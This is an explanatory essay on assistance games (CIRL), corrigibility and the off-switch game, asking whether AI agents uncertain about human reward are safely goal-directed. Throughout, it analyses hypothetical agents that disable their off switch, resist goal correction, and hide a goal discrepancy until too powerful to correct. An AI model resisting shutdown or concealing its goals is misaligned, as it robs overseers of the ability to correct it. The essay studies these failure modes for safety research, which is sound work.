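# Whether AI agents that are uncertain about human reward are safely goal-directed

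## Assistance games and the worry about goal-directed AI

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine both work toward the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to infer it from her behaviour. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell, introduced the model in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring someone's goal from their behaviour. The researchers were responding to a safety problem. Designers seldom manage to write down the goal they really have, and an AI system that competently pursues a goal fixed in advance has reasons to stop people from switching it off or changing that goal. Russell argues that a machine uncertain about the goal would lack those reasons, so it would let people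 correct it while still pursuing a goal.

### Why an agent with a fixed goal resists correction

In AI, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls the usual way of building one the standard model, in which designers supply an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Often the objective is a reward function R(s, a), which assigns a number to taking action a in state s of the world. The agent knows R but cannot be sure where its actions will lead, so it chooses the policy (way of acting) with the highest expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

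Suppose a robot earns 1 for delivering a cup of coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves its off switch alone, its expected reward is 0.9. If it can disable the switch without losing any reward, it can raise this to 1, so a reward maximiser will do so even though its reward function has no term for staying on. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use Russell's phrase "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" to counter the view that an AI would resist shutdown only if someone programmed it to preserve itself.

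Staying switched on, gaining resources and keeping one's goal unchanged are instrumental subgoals, meaning that they are useful for almost any goal an agent might have. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro named the last of these "goal-content integrity". Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) explain the reasoning behind it in *Corrigibility*. An agent that maximises a utility function U (utility plays the same part here as reward) ranks possible futures by U. If its programmers replace U with another function U*, the agent will work for U* instead, and that future will usually rank low by U. The ranking stays the same even if the agent knows that its programmers meant to give it U* all along. That knowledge only adds an incentive to hide the discrepancy, perhaps by acting like a U* maximiser until it is too powerful to correct.

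These arguments establish that an agent has an incentive, but it can act on that incentive only if it has the means. Soares and colleagues likewise note that it is easy to program a simple agent to stop when a button is pressed, and that problems arise when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the button or talking people out of pressing it.

None of this would matter much if designers could write down the right objective, but Russell thinks the chance of that is very small outside artificial settings such as a chessboard. A standard textbook example is a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, whose best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. Russell's real-world example is the software that selects content on social media. He holds that these algorithms, built to maximise clicks, learn to make their users more predictable.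 For this he cites a magazine article he co-wrote, so the example is better read as an illustration of the worry than as evidence for it.

### Russell's three principles

Russell locates the mistake in a definition that AI took over from human beings. People count as intelligent when their actions can be expected to achieve their own objectives, and that is reasonable, since people are entitled to have objectives. Machines, he says, should be pursuing ours. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) turns this into three principles:

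1. "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." On this principle the machine has no interests of its own to defend.
2. "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." Designers no longer have to get the objective right before they start.
3. "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour." What people do while the machine is running, including their attempts to stop it, counts as evidence.

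The last of these is important because, as Russell concedes, uncertainty about the objective affects an agent's behavior only while the agent can still get more evidence about it. If it can't, its odds on the possible objectives are fixed, and it acts exactly as it would if its objective were their weighted average, as in the standard model.

Russell thinks the principles are crucial to building machines "of arbitrary intelligence" that are provably beneficial to people, and he says such a machine will in general defer to human control. *The Off-Switch Game* proves part of this in a one-step model where the human is rational enough that her decision is worth waiting for.

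### The game, and one morning of it

The assistance game expresses the principles mathematically. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it by the ingredients below. The right-hand column gives an example, with invented numbers, of a household assistant whose owner likes either tea or coffee.

| Symbol | Meaning | Household assistant |
|---|---|---|
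| S | Possible states s of the world | What is on the kitchen counter |
| AH, AR | Actions open to the human and to the robot | She can reach for the teapot or the coffee pot; it can make tea, make coffee or ask |
| T | Probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | Making tea nearly always produces tea |
| Θ | Possible values of the reward parameter θ | Tea, coffee |
| R(s, aH, aR; θ) | The reward, the same for both players | 1 if she gets the drink she likes, 0 if not, minus 0.1 if the assistant has to ask |
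| P0(s, θ) | The prior: starting probabilities, known to both | 0.4 for tea, 0.6 for coffee |
| γ | Discount factor | Not needed for a single morning |

The starting state and θ are drawn from P0, and only the human sees θ. At each step, the human and the robot see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did, and they share the same reward. The robot keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over θ, and updates it as it watches the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and this belief, so the robot can act optimally without remembering the rest of the history.

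The 2016 definition has the two players choose their actions at each step together. It is simpler to let the human go first, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) do in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. This morning the owner reaches for the teapot. To learn from that, the assistant needs a model of how her behaviour depends on her tastes. Say it assumes that she is noisily rational, meaning that she mostly does what suits her and occasionally slips: a tea drinker reaches for the teapot nine times in ten, a coffee drinker one time in ten. Bayes' rule then gives

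P(tea | teapot) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86.

The assistant's belief that she wants tea has risen from 0.4 to 0.86. If it makes tea now, the expected reward is 0.86. If it asks first and gets a truthful answer, it is certain to make the right drink, so the expected reward is 1 minus 0.1 for bothering her, or 0.9. It therefore asks. If it had also seen her reach for the teapot on an earlier day, its belief would be about 0.98, and it would make the tea without asking. Nobody wrote a rule telling the assistant to ask; it asks because doing so has the higher expected reward.

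Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised *Human Compatible* for his newsletter, matches each principle to a part of the model. The shared reward represents the machine's single objective, and the hidden θ represents its uncertainty. The assumption that the human acts to further the reward lets the robot treat her behaviour as evidence.

An assistance game differs from plain inverse reinforcement learning in two ways. First, the assistant is rewarded when the owner has her coffee, whereas a robot that copied her reward function as its own would, as Hadfield-Menell once put it, try to drink coffee itself. Second, the owner knows that the assistant is learning from her, whereas ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats a person as if she were acting alone and unobserved. She may therefore do better by teaching, for instance by leaving the teapot out the night before as a hint,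 even though that doesn't help make the tea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that demonstrating a task as efficiently as possible is generally not the best way to convey what one wants.

### A definition of a problem

CIRL's inventors offered it as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, rather than as a design to build. The problem is how to get a machine to act for what people actually value. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, Hadfield-Menell describes CIRL as "a definition of how a human and a robot system together can be rational", given fixed preferences and a fully observable world. On the AXRP podcast in 2021, he called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He also said that building current AI systems as solutions to assistance games would not, on its own, meaningfully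 reduce the risk of catastrophe, because methods for tracking uncertainty about objectives were not good enough for systems powerful enough to be a threat.

CIRL is also deliberately the simplest member of its family. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis (2021), calls it the base case. It assumes one human, whose preferences never change and who knows them from the start. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell granted that this last assumption may fail. A child, or a visitor from a society without tea or coffee, has to try both before her choices reveal anything about her tastes.

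Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe exact solutions as generally intractable even in the base case, and their own method covers a special class of games in which a single human action can identify the goal. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, present what they call the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. In the long run, these algorithms secure at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The guarantee assumes that the human also follows an algorithm, which limits how far it applies to actual people.

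So the difficulty of building a CIRL agent does not settle very much. The claim is that such an agent, if one existed, would have an incentive to accept correction, and this could be true or false even if no one ever builds one.

### Corrigibility, and what would count as safe

Accepting correction is usually called corrigibility. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they require at least four things of it. It must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tell the programmers. And it must preserve their ability to correct or shut it down as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so that any agent it creates is also corrigible.

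This is much more than deference, which means leaving a decision to the human when the agent could make it alone. An agent that waits while its owner decides whether to switch it off has met part of the first requirement, but it might still deceive her later.

Soares and colleagues also doubted, a year before the CIRL paper appeared, that uncertainty about utility would make a machine corrigible. They imagine programmers who tell a machine to maximise people's internal satisfaction and to learn what satisfies them. The programmers expect that they can correct any problem by expressing dissatisfaction. Instead, the machine investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it resists being turned off because it could then no longer drug anyone. The machine is uncertain and learns from people, but no observation will correct the mistake, because it is in the formula that defines what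 the machine learns. A defender of assistance games can reply that "internal satisfaction" was never the human's real reward function. That is true, but somebody still has to specify which reward functions the machine will consider and how behaviour counts as evidence about them.

"Goal-directed" also needs a definition. Shah's essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out that one can model any behaviour as maximising expected utility. A stone in a field, for example, maximises a utility function that assigns the highest value to lying still. To exclude stones, the term has to mean that the best way to predict what the agent will do in a new situation is to ask what would achieve some goal. Here, an agent is safely goal-directed if it pursues an objective competently and lacks the dangerous instrumental subgoals: keeping itself running against people's wishes,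 protecting its goal from correction, and acquiring resources and influence that its task does not require. The definition includes competence because a machine that does nothing has no dangerous subgoals but is also useless.

Whether an assistance-game agent fits that description depends on four questions. Is it goal-directed at all, given that it does not know its goal? Does its uncertainty lead it to defer to the human, and under what assumptions about the human? Does it still defer once it has learned most of what it can, or when its model of human preferences is wrong? Do agents with no fixed goal, or systems that follow a community's norms without trying to maximise anyone's values, do any better?

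## Does an agent that serves an unknown goal count as goal-directed?

Shah regards an agent that serves an unknown goal as a borderline case. In 2019, replying to readers of his essay *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, he distinguished three kinds of AI system. Some optimise a known, definite utility function, like the coffee robot that gets a utility of 1 for delivering coffee. Some, like a CIRL agent, optimise a utility function that they are uncertain about and learn about from people. Others, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses by looking up each move in a table, maximise no simple utility function. Shah thinks that the first kind is clearly goal-directed and that the third is not. He says CIRL is "in this weird in-between place", because a goal drives the agent's actions but the goal comes from somebody else.

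If an assistance-game agent is goal-directed, the arguments about instrumental subgoals apply to it, and it can be safe only if its particular goal gives it no reason to adopt dangerous subgoals. Otherwise, those arguments may not apply.

### What predicts the assistant's behaviour

Shah's test for goal-directedness, introduced earlier, is whether knowing an agent's goal lets one predict what it will do in a new situation. His earlier essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One searches through continuations to find the best move under the rules, and the other uses a lookup table. They play identically until the rules change so that three in a row loses. The searching program plays the new game perfectly too, while the lookup table loses to any half-competent opponent. Knowing the goal of winning therefore lets one predict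 how the searching program will play the new game, but not how the lookup table will.

Two obvious candidates for the household assistant's goal are "make coffee" and "give this owner whatever she wants". As long as the owner wants coffee every morning, both goals predict that the assistant will make it, but their predictions differ once her tastes change.

In the earlier example, the assistant saw its owner reach for the teapot and asked what she wanted. Suppose she truthfully answered "tea", which made the assistant certain that she is a tea drinker. Months later she stops liking tea and starts reaching for the coffee pot. In the basic model θ never changes, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of 0, so the assistant treats each reach as one of the slips that a tea drinker makes one time in ten, and it keeps making tea every morning. The goal "make tea" now predicts its behaviour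 more simply than "whatever she wants", which works only if we add that the assistant is permanently convinced that she wants tea.

The designers can fix this by telling the assistant that tastes change. Suppose it assumes a 1 per cent chance each night that she switches, considers each morning by itself, and counts only her reaches as evidence. After her first reach for the coffee pot, the probability that she wants coffee is

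(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.08,

so it makes tea again. After the second reach the probability is about 0.48, and the assistant asks. "Whatever she wants" now predicts the change of drink, and "make tea" doesn't. So which goal the assistant appears to have depends partly on what its designers assumed about how people change. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do let preferences vary from one round to the next, but they require the whole sequence to be fixed before play begins. An owner who comes to like coffee because the assistant kept serving it falls outside their guarantee, and they prove that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally when preferences can adapt.

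If a lodger replaces the owner in the kitchen, it is no longer clear who "this person" is. If θ stands for the owner's tastes, the assistant should ignore what the lodger reaches for, or treat it as evidence of what the owner would want for her lodger. If θ stands for the tastes of whoever is at the counter, the assistant should start learning again. If its model has no variable for who is there, the assistant will mistake the lodger for the owner and conclude that her tastes are odd. The first two designs are both goal-directed by Shah's test, but they carry different risks. An agent that serves the owner has reason to resist a lodger who tries to redirect it, even when the lodger is right. If the agent serves whoever is present, anyone who takes over the kitchen also gains control of the agent.

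There is some experimental evidence that an assistance-game agent can pursue the higher-level goal. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help build houses in the video game Minecraft. Only the human knows which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses she wants. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each block correctly placed or broken, and −1 for each incorrect action. The researchers tested the assistant on houses unseen in training, alongside a program that imitates human players. The assistant built about 27 per cent of the house and cut the simulated human's building actions from about 200 to 158. In one case with a human player, the assistant built the walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the right height and broke the others, which an agent that simply wanted tall walls would have had no reason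 to do.

The Minecraft experiment supports the claim that the goal "build what this player wants" can predict an agent's behaviour in new houses, including when the player corrects it. It doesn't test whether the assistant would let the player switch it off.

### The unknown goal as a hidden fact about the world

If the human's policy is fixed, solving an assistance game is the same as solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent acting in a world it can't fully see. Laidlaw and colleagues credit this result to a 2020 paper by Shah and others.

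1. Fix the human's policy π(aH | s, θ), the probability that she takes action aH in state s if her tastes are θ. In the household example, a tea drinker reaches for the teapot with probability 0.9.
2. Make θ part of the state. The new state is the pair (s, θ), of which the assistant sees s but not θ.
3. Treat the human as part of the environment. If the assistant takes action aR, the probability of moving from (s, θ) to (s′, θ) is the sum over her possible actions of π(aH | s, θ) T(s′ | s, aH, aR).
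4. Average the reward over her actions in the same way: r(s, θ, aR) = Σ π(aH | s, θ) R(s, aH, aR; θ).
5. Treat each action of hers as an observation, from which the assistant updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule, as it did when she reached for the teapot.

The result is an ordinary single-agent problem with one reward function, r, which stays the same however much the assistant learns. The assistant knows r completely, including that tea for a tea drinker is worth 1 and coffee is worth 0. It doesn't know which kind of drinker it is facing, but that is now a fact about the world, like the contents of a closed cupboard.

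At this level, a CIRL agent belongs with the systems that optimise a known, definite utility function. Its uncertainty doesn't make its goal less definite, just as a mouse can have a definite goal without knowing where the cheese is. The agent behaves the same whether we write θ into the reward function and call it uncertain about its goal, or write θ into the state and call it uncertain about the world.

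The lower-level goal can also become definite. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an assistance game in which the agent learns nothing about the reward function until the human communicates all of it in a single action. If the game has a solution, it has one in which the agent follows an optimal policy for that reward function from then on, and so behaves like an agent with an ordinary fixed goal.

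The five steps assume that the human's policy is fixed. If she adapts to the assistant, for instance by leaving the teapot out as a hint, she is no longer just part of its environment, and *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the problem is then a game and not a POMDP. Adding an imaginary coordinator that instructs both players turns the game back into a POMDP, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains how this works for cooperative games in general. The coordinator sees only what both players see, so it cannot choose the human's action, which has to depend on her private knowledge. Instead it chooses a prescription, a rule that tells her what to do for each thing she might privately know. With two possible tastes and two pots to reach for, there are four such rules: always the teapot, always the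 coffee pot, the pot she likes, or the pot she doesn't. The assistant has three actions, so the coordinator has twelve choices at each step. This number grows exponentially with the number of possible tastes, so the method works only for very small games.

There is still only one fixed reward function, but the human and the assistant maximise it together. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that the solution is optimal only if the human always picks the optimal action. If she doesn't follow her part of the plan, the assistant's part, which assumes that she does, may not get her what she wants.

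### The racing car

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the same point without mathematics in his exchange with Shah under *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*. In his example, an agent whose goal is to make a racing car as fast as possible has to study the car, for instance by finding out how the engine responds to different fuels and how the tyres respond to the weather. An agent whose goal is that its human overseer achieves her goals has to study her in much the same way, by learning what food she likes and how she reacts to different experiences. Byrnes sees no fundamental difference between the two agents, but he thinks there is a very important practical one, because the agent that serves the human doesn't seem to have problematic instrumental subgoals. Shah replied that this was basically right.

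The comparison shows that uncertainty alone can't explain the difference between the two agents, since the racing agent is uncertain too. The difference depends on what each agent is uncertain about. Nothing the car does can show the racing agent that speed was the wrong goal. If the mechanic reaches for the off switch, the agent learns at most something about the mechanic, and it still loses the chance to make the car faster. The assistant is uncertain about the goal itself, so when the owner reaches for its off switch, she gives it evidence about what would count as success.

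The assistant can still have instrumental subgoals. It can't help her if it is switched off, and money or computing power would be as useful for satisfying her tastes as for tuning an engine. Byrnes must be claiming that her wishes keep these subgoals in check, since she usually doesn't want the assistant to acquire things against her will. That requires the assistant's idea of what she wants to be right, or at least open to correction, and Byrnes doubted that too. When he read the CIRL papers and Russell's book, he kept wondering how anyone would make sure that an AI had the goal "the human gets what they want", and not a proxy that matches it in familiar situations but diverges in new ones. Shah thought this was a reasonable criticism of Russell's third principle. If the agent translates human behaviour into inaccurate beliefs about preferences, which he considers quite likely, it will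 learn some other goal, possibly with catastrophic results.

Shah had earlier gone further. In a note added to *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, he wrote that an agent is not itself goal-directed if it behaves in a goal-directed way only because it is looking at some other agent. A reader objected that "do what this other agent likes" is a goal like any other, and that excluding it seemed ad hoc. Shah broadly agreed and said he would no longer call such an agent "not goal-directed", though he still considers it importantly different from an agent with its own goal.

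### Why having a utility function settles little

Someone might object that the POMDP argument would count too many things as goal-directed. It shows that a CIRL agent maximises a fixed function, but so does any agent that always does the same thing after the same history. Such an agent maximises the utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if a is the action the agent takes after history h, and 0 otherwise. Even a broken assistant that makes tea on Tuesdays and does nothing on other days maximises a function of this kind.

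Shah argues that coherence arguments don't show that a superintelligent agent must be goal-directed. According to these arguments, an agent that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility can be exploited, for instance through a series of trades that leave it where it started but poorer. They conclude that a superintelligent agent, which would avoid this, must maximise expected utility. Shah's objection is that even behaviour with no goal maximises some utility function, so maximising one doesn't make an agent goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts his argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* likewise argues that coherence exerts some pressure towards goal-directedness. That is a separate question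 from whether a CIRL agent is already goal-directed.

However, U can't be used to predict what the agent will do, because writing it down requires already knowing what the agent does after every history. The designers can write down r before they build the assistant, and anyone who knows r and the assistant's beliefs can work out what it will do in a house it has never entered. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* accordingly includes a restricted space of goals among the properties that a behavioural account of goal-directedness needs. Shah wants "human well-being" to count as a goal and "follow this particular policy" not to, but he admits that he doesn't know how to draw the line in theory. "She gets what she wants" seems to count as a goal, because it is short, describes the world rather than the agent's own actions, and applies in new situations.

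The objection does show that one can't infer a trained system's goal from the reward function in its design. In the Minecraft experiments, for example, Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts a policy by trial and error. Early in training, most of its attempts to place or break blocks were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to build little or nothing. In the tests, its contribution to the house was indistinguishable from zero. It had the same r as the successful assistant, but someone who predicted its behaviour from the goal "build what this player wants" would have been wrong nearly all the time.

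### Measuring goal-directedness

To say how goal-directed a trained system is, and towards what, one has to look at its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a way of doing this based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision D made after an observation s, it takes three steps:

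1. Choose a candidate utility function U.
2. Predict the agent's behaviour on the hypothesis that it pursues U with some degree of competence β. The prediction gives each action d a probability proportional to exp(β · E[U | d, s]), so β = 0 means acting at random and a very large β means always choosing the best action.
3. Find the β that predicts the agent's actual behaviour best, and calculate how much better it does than random guessing:

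MEG = max over β of E[log πβ(D | s) − log(1/n)], where n is the number of actions.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its MEG for getting cheese is 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, its MEG is log 2, or 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

The same formula applies to a simplified household assistant that makes either tea or coffee and cannot ask which one its owner wants. In the first setting, half of its owners prefer tea and half prefer coffee. They reach for the pot they prefer nine times in ten, and the assistant makes whichever drink they reach for. In the second setting, its only owner always prefers coffee but reaches for the teapot one time in ten, and the assistant always makes coffee.

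| Candidate goal | MEG with mixed owners | MEG with the confirmed coffee drinker |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee gets made | 0 | 0.69 |
| The owner gets the drink she likes | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| The owner gets the drink she reaches for | 0.69 | 0.37 |

Only "the owner gets the drink she likes" predicts the assistant perfectly in both settings. An assistant that serves the owner can't be told from one that just makes coffee if we test it only with the coffee drinker, or from one that has learned the sort of proxy Byrnes describes and cares only about the owner's reaches if we test it only with the mixed owners. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations the agent actually encounters, and they suggest that one may have to change those situations to tell true goals from spurious ones. For a CIRL agent, that means changing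 the owner's tastes or replacing her.

The result also depends on which variables the person measuring includes. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if an agent takes instructions, its goal-directedness is fully measured only when the candidate goals refer to the instruction. The same must be true of the owner's tastes, which are harder to include because the person measuring usually can't observe them either. At the other extreme, if the candidate goals can refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is the same problem as with U.

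A high score doesn't mean the agent is safe. As defined, MEG is the same for a policy that maximizes something and one that minimizes it, so an assistant that always made the drink its owner disliked could also score 0.69 for "the owner gets the drink she likes". The researchers note that scores for minimizing could be given a minus sign, but they chose the simpler version. They tested the measure only in small grid-world experiments, and warn that it may be intractable to compute in larger settings.

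A later paper, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), argues that success at a task reflects capability more than goal-directedness. It instead estimates a model's capabilities from its performance on subtasks, then measures how far the model uses them. By this standard, an assistant that could easily find out what its owner wants but guesses anyway would be less goal-directed than one that asks. The test requires a known goal, so it could measure how hard an assistant works for its owner only if the experimenter knew what the owner wanted.

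*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises a more serious problem. A system with the wrong internal goal could still behave well when that is useful to it, so the paper combines behavioural tests with probes of the model's internal representations. In a CIRL agent, one would look for a representation that works as a belief about θ, and check that it changes when the human does something informative and that the agent's choices change with it. Finding this would be better evidence that the agent's goal is "whatever she wants" than seeing it make the right drink, however many times.

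### The sense that matters for safety

An assistance-game agent is therefore goal-directed in its formal structure and, if training succeeds, by Shah's predictive test. His in-between category is best understood as describing where the goal's content comes from. The agent's goal-directedness supports Russell's claim that such a machine could be competent, and it means that the arguments about instrumental subgoals apply.

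The predictive sense of "goal-directed" is the one to use for safety, and the new situations that matter most are those in which people try to stop the agent, correct it or give it a different task. Shah points out that the remark about not being able to fetch the coffee if you're dead is a prediction of this kind. He also treats acquiring power and resources as a consequence of pursuing a goal over the long term, not as part of what "goal-directed" means. On this view, an agent could be fully goal-directed and not resist, provided that resisting would not help it achieve its goal.

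The assistant has no reason to protect the goal "make tea" from an owner who no longer wants tea, as long as its model allows for that change. But it does have a fixed higher-level goal, and the reasoning of Soares and colleagues about goal preservation applies to that goal. Suppose its designers discover that they were wrong about how people's reaches reveal their tastes, and want to replace that part of the program. Judged by the assistant's present r and beliefs, a version that reads people differently will serve them worse, so the assistant has a reason to object. If its model lets it treat the designers' request as evidence that it misreads people, that evidence may outweigh the reason to object. If its model doesn't allow this, the assistant will protect its mistaken idea of what people want, just as the coffee robot protects its deliveries.

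## How uncertainty about reward gives an agent a reason to defer

An assistance-game agent has a reason to let a person stop it if it expects her to do so only when stopping is better for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in the off-switch game, a model with a single decision, and found that the strength of the reason depends on how unsure the agent is about what she wants and how well it expects her to choose.

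### One decision and an off switch

Suppose the household assistant is thinking of throwing out some old boxes in the hall. If its owner wants the space, this is worth 10 to her. If she was keeping the boxes, it is worth −10. She knows which, and the assistant doesn't. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act (a), throwing out the boxes without giving her a chance to intervene and disabling its off switch if it has to. This is worth U, which is either 10 or −10.
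- It can switch itself off (s), which is worth 0.
- It can wait (w(a)), telling her what it means to do and leaving the decision to her. If she presses the off switch the outcome is worth 0, and if she lets the assistant go ahead it is worth U.

As in any assistance game, both players get the same payoff. Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the action go ahead when it is worth U to her. The incentive to defer is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better of the other two options:

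Δ = E[π(U) U] − max{E[U], 0}.

If the assistant thinks there is a 0.6 chance that she wants the space, acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If she never makes a mistake, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she stops the assistant whenever acting would do harm. So Δ = 6 − 2 = 4, and the assistant waits.

The agent gains by waiting because the owner's decision depends on U. Suppose instead that lightning might trip the switch, with a probability of one half. Leaving the switch exposed is then worth half of 2, or 1, which is less than acting at once. A random interruption always makes waiting worth something between acting and switching off, so waiting can't beat the better of the two. The agent therefore has reason to protect its switch from lightning but not from its owner. The coffee robot's reward is fixed, so it has the same reason to prevent a shutdown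 by its owner as one caused by lightning.

### Deferring to someone who never errs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' first theorem covers a rational human, who lets the action go ahead exactly when U is at least 0. In that case

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] Pr(U < 0) }.

The first term is what waiting gains over switching off, and the second is what it gains over acting. For the boxes they are 6 and 4, and the smaller one matters because it is the gain over the agent's best alternative. Neither term can be negative, so waiting is never worse than deciding alone. If the agent thinks the action could be good or bad, both terms are positive and waiting is strictly better. This is true even if the agent is very confident. At a probability of 0.99 that she wants the space, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9.

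Earlier work had not achieved a strictly positive incentive to defer. Soares and colleagues had tried to add terms to a utility function so that an agent would accept being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues read the results as showing that this approach could at best make the agent indifferent between disabling the switch and shutting down. If disabling the switch has even a small advantage, an otherwise indifferent agent can choose to disable it.

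The paper's first corollary is that, for an agent certain of the human's preferences U, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational. Suppose the assistant knows that throwing out the boxes is worth 10, and its owner wrongly stops it one time in ten. Waiting is then worth 9, so Δ = −1. If it knows the action is worth −10 and she wrongly allows it one time in ten, waiting is worth −1 and switching off is worth 0, so Δ is again −1. Δ rises to 0 only if she never errs.

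Even then, asking only ties with acting, and any loss from asking breaks the tie. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that an agent certain of the reward would then avoid supervision even by a perfectly rational human. An agent that is merely confident can also lose enough by asking to outweigh its incentive. In the 0.99 case Δ is only 0.1, so an assistant that lost more than that by bothering its owner would go ahead without asking. The theorem guarantees a positive incentive when the agent loses nothing by asking, but the incentive may be small.

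### Why uncertainty is not enough

One line of algebra shows why uncertainty matters, as Russell concedes, only while the agent can still get more evidence. If an agent that can learn nothing more gives probability P(θ) to each reward function R_θ, the expected total reward of a policy is

Σ_θ P(θ) E[Σ γᵗ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ R̄(sₜ, aₜ)], where R̄ = Σ_θ P(θ) R_θ.

The two sides are equal because nothing the agent sees depends on θ, so it will do the same things whichever reward function is true. It can then replace all its candidate reward functions with their average, R̄.

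When the agent can wait for its owner, the equation fails. She lets it remove the boxes if she wants the space and stops it if she doesn't, so the outcome is correlated with θ. An agent that averaged first would ignore this correlation. It would value acting at 2, expect her to allow the action with probability 0.6, and so value waiting at 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Because acting seems better, it would disable its switch. An agent with the same beliefs that evaluates the two possibilities separately values waiting at 6.

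Benavoli and colleagues simulated this difference. They generated 1,000 artificial people with randomly drawn utility functions, and a robot learned about each one from 30 noisy comparisons between options. When the robot kept only its single best estimate of the utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, it never deferred. When it kept a probability distribution, even a roughly approximated one, it deferred in some cases. The result follows from their proofs, so it confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how a real AI system would behave. It does illustrate that learning preferences from people isn't enough to make a system defer if the system then treats its estimate as exact.

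### Deferring is not the same as learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as "exactly analogous" to a theorem about the value of information. Neth (2025) sets out a version of it in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Suppose an agent will learn one of several pieces of evidence E and then choose an action f. Good showed that

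Σ_E P(E) max_f E[f | E] ≥ max_f E[f].

The left side is the expected value of learning before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Free information can't make the agent worse off in expectation, since it can always ignore what it has learned and do what it would have done anyway. (Good assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.)

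Neth points out that an agent that waits in the off-switch game gives up the option of overruling the human, whereas an agent that learns keeps all its options. His example adapts one of Russell's, in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking her and doing as she says is worth 40.5 on average. But if her answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, perhaps because Rob mishears or because she deceives herself about what she wants, Rob does better to book without asking.

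At an error rate of 2 per cent, deferring to Alice is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. So Good's theorem holds, since Rob loses nothing by listening to Alice, but he still has no reason to obey her.

Rewriting the definition of Δ shows when listening leads to obeying:

Δ = min{ −Pr(she presses) E[U | she presses], Pr(she allows) E[U | she allows] }.

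For Δ to be positive, the agent must expect the action to be bad after seeing the human press the switch, and good after seeing her allow it. So the agent leaves the decision to her only if it would have followed her answer anyway. People want more than this from an off switch, because they need one most when a machine still believes it is right after hearing their objection.

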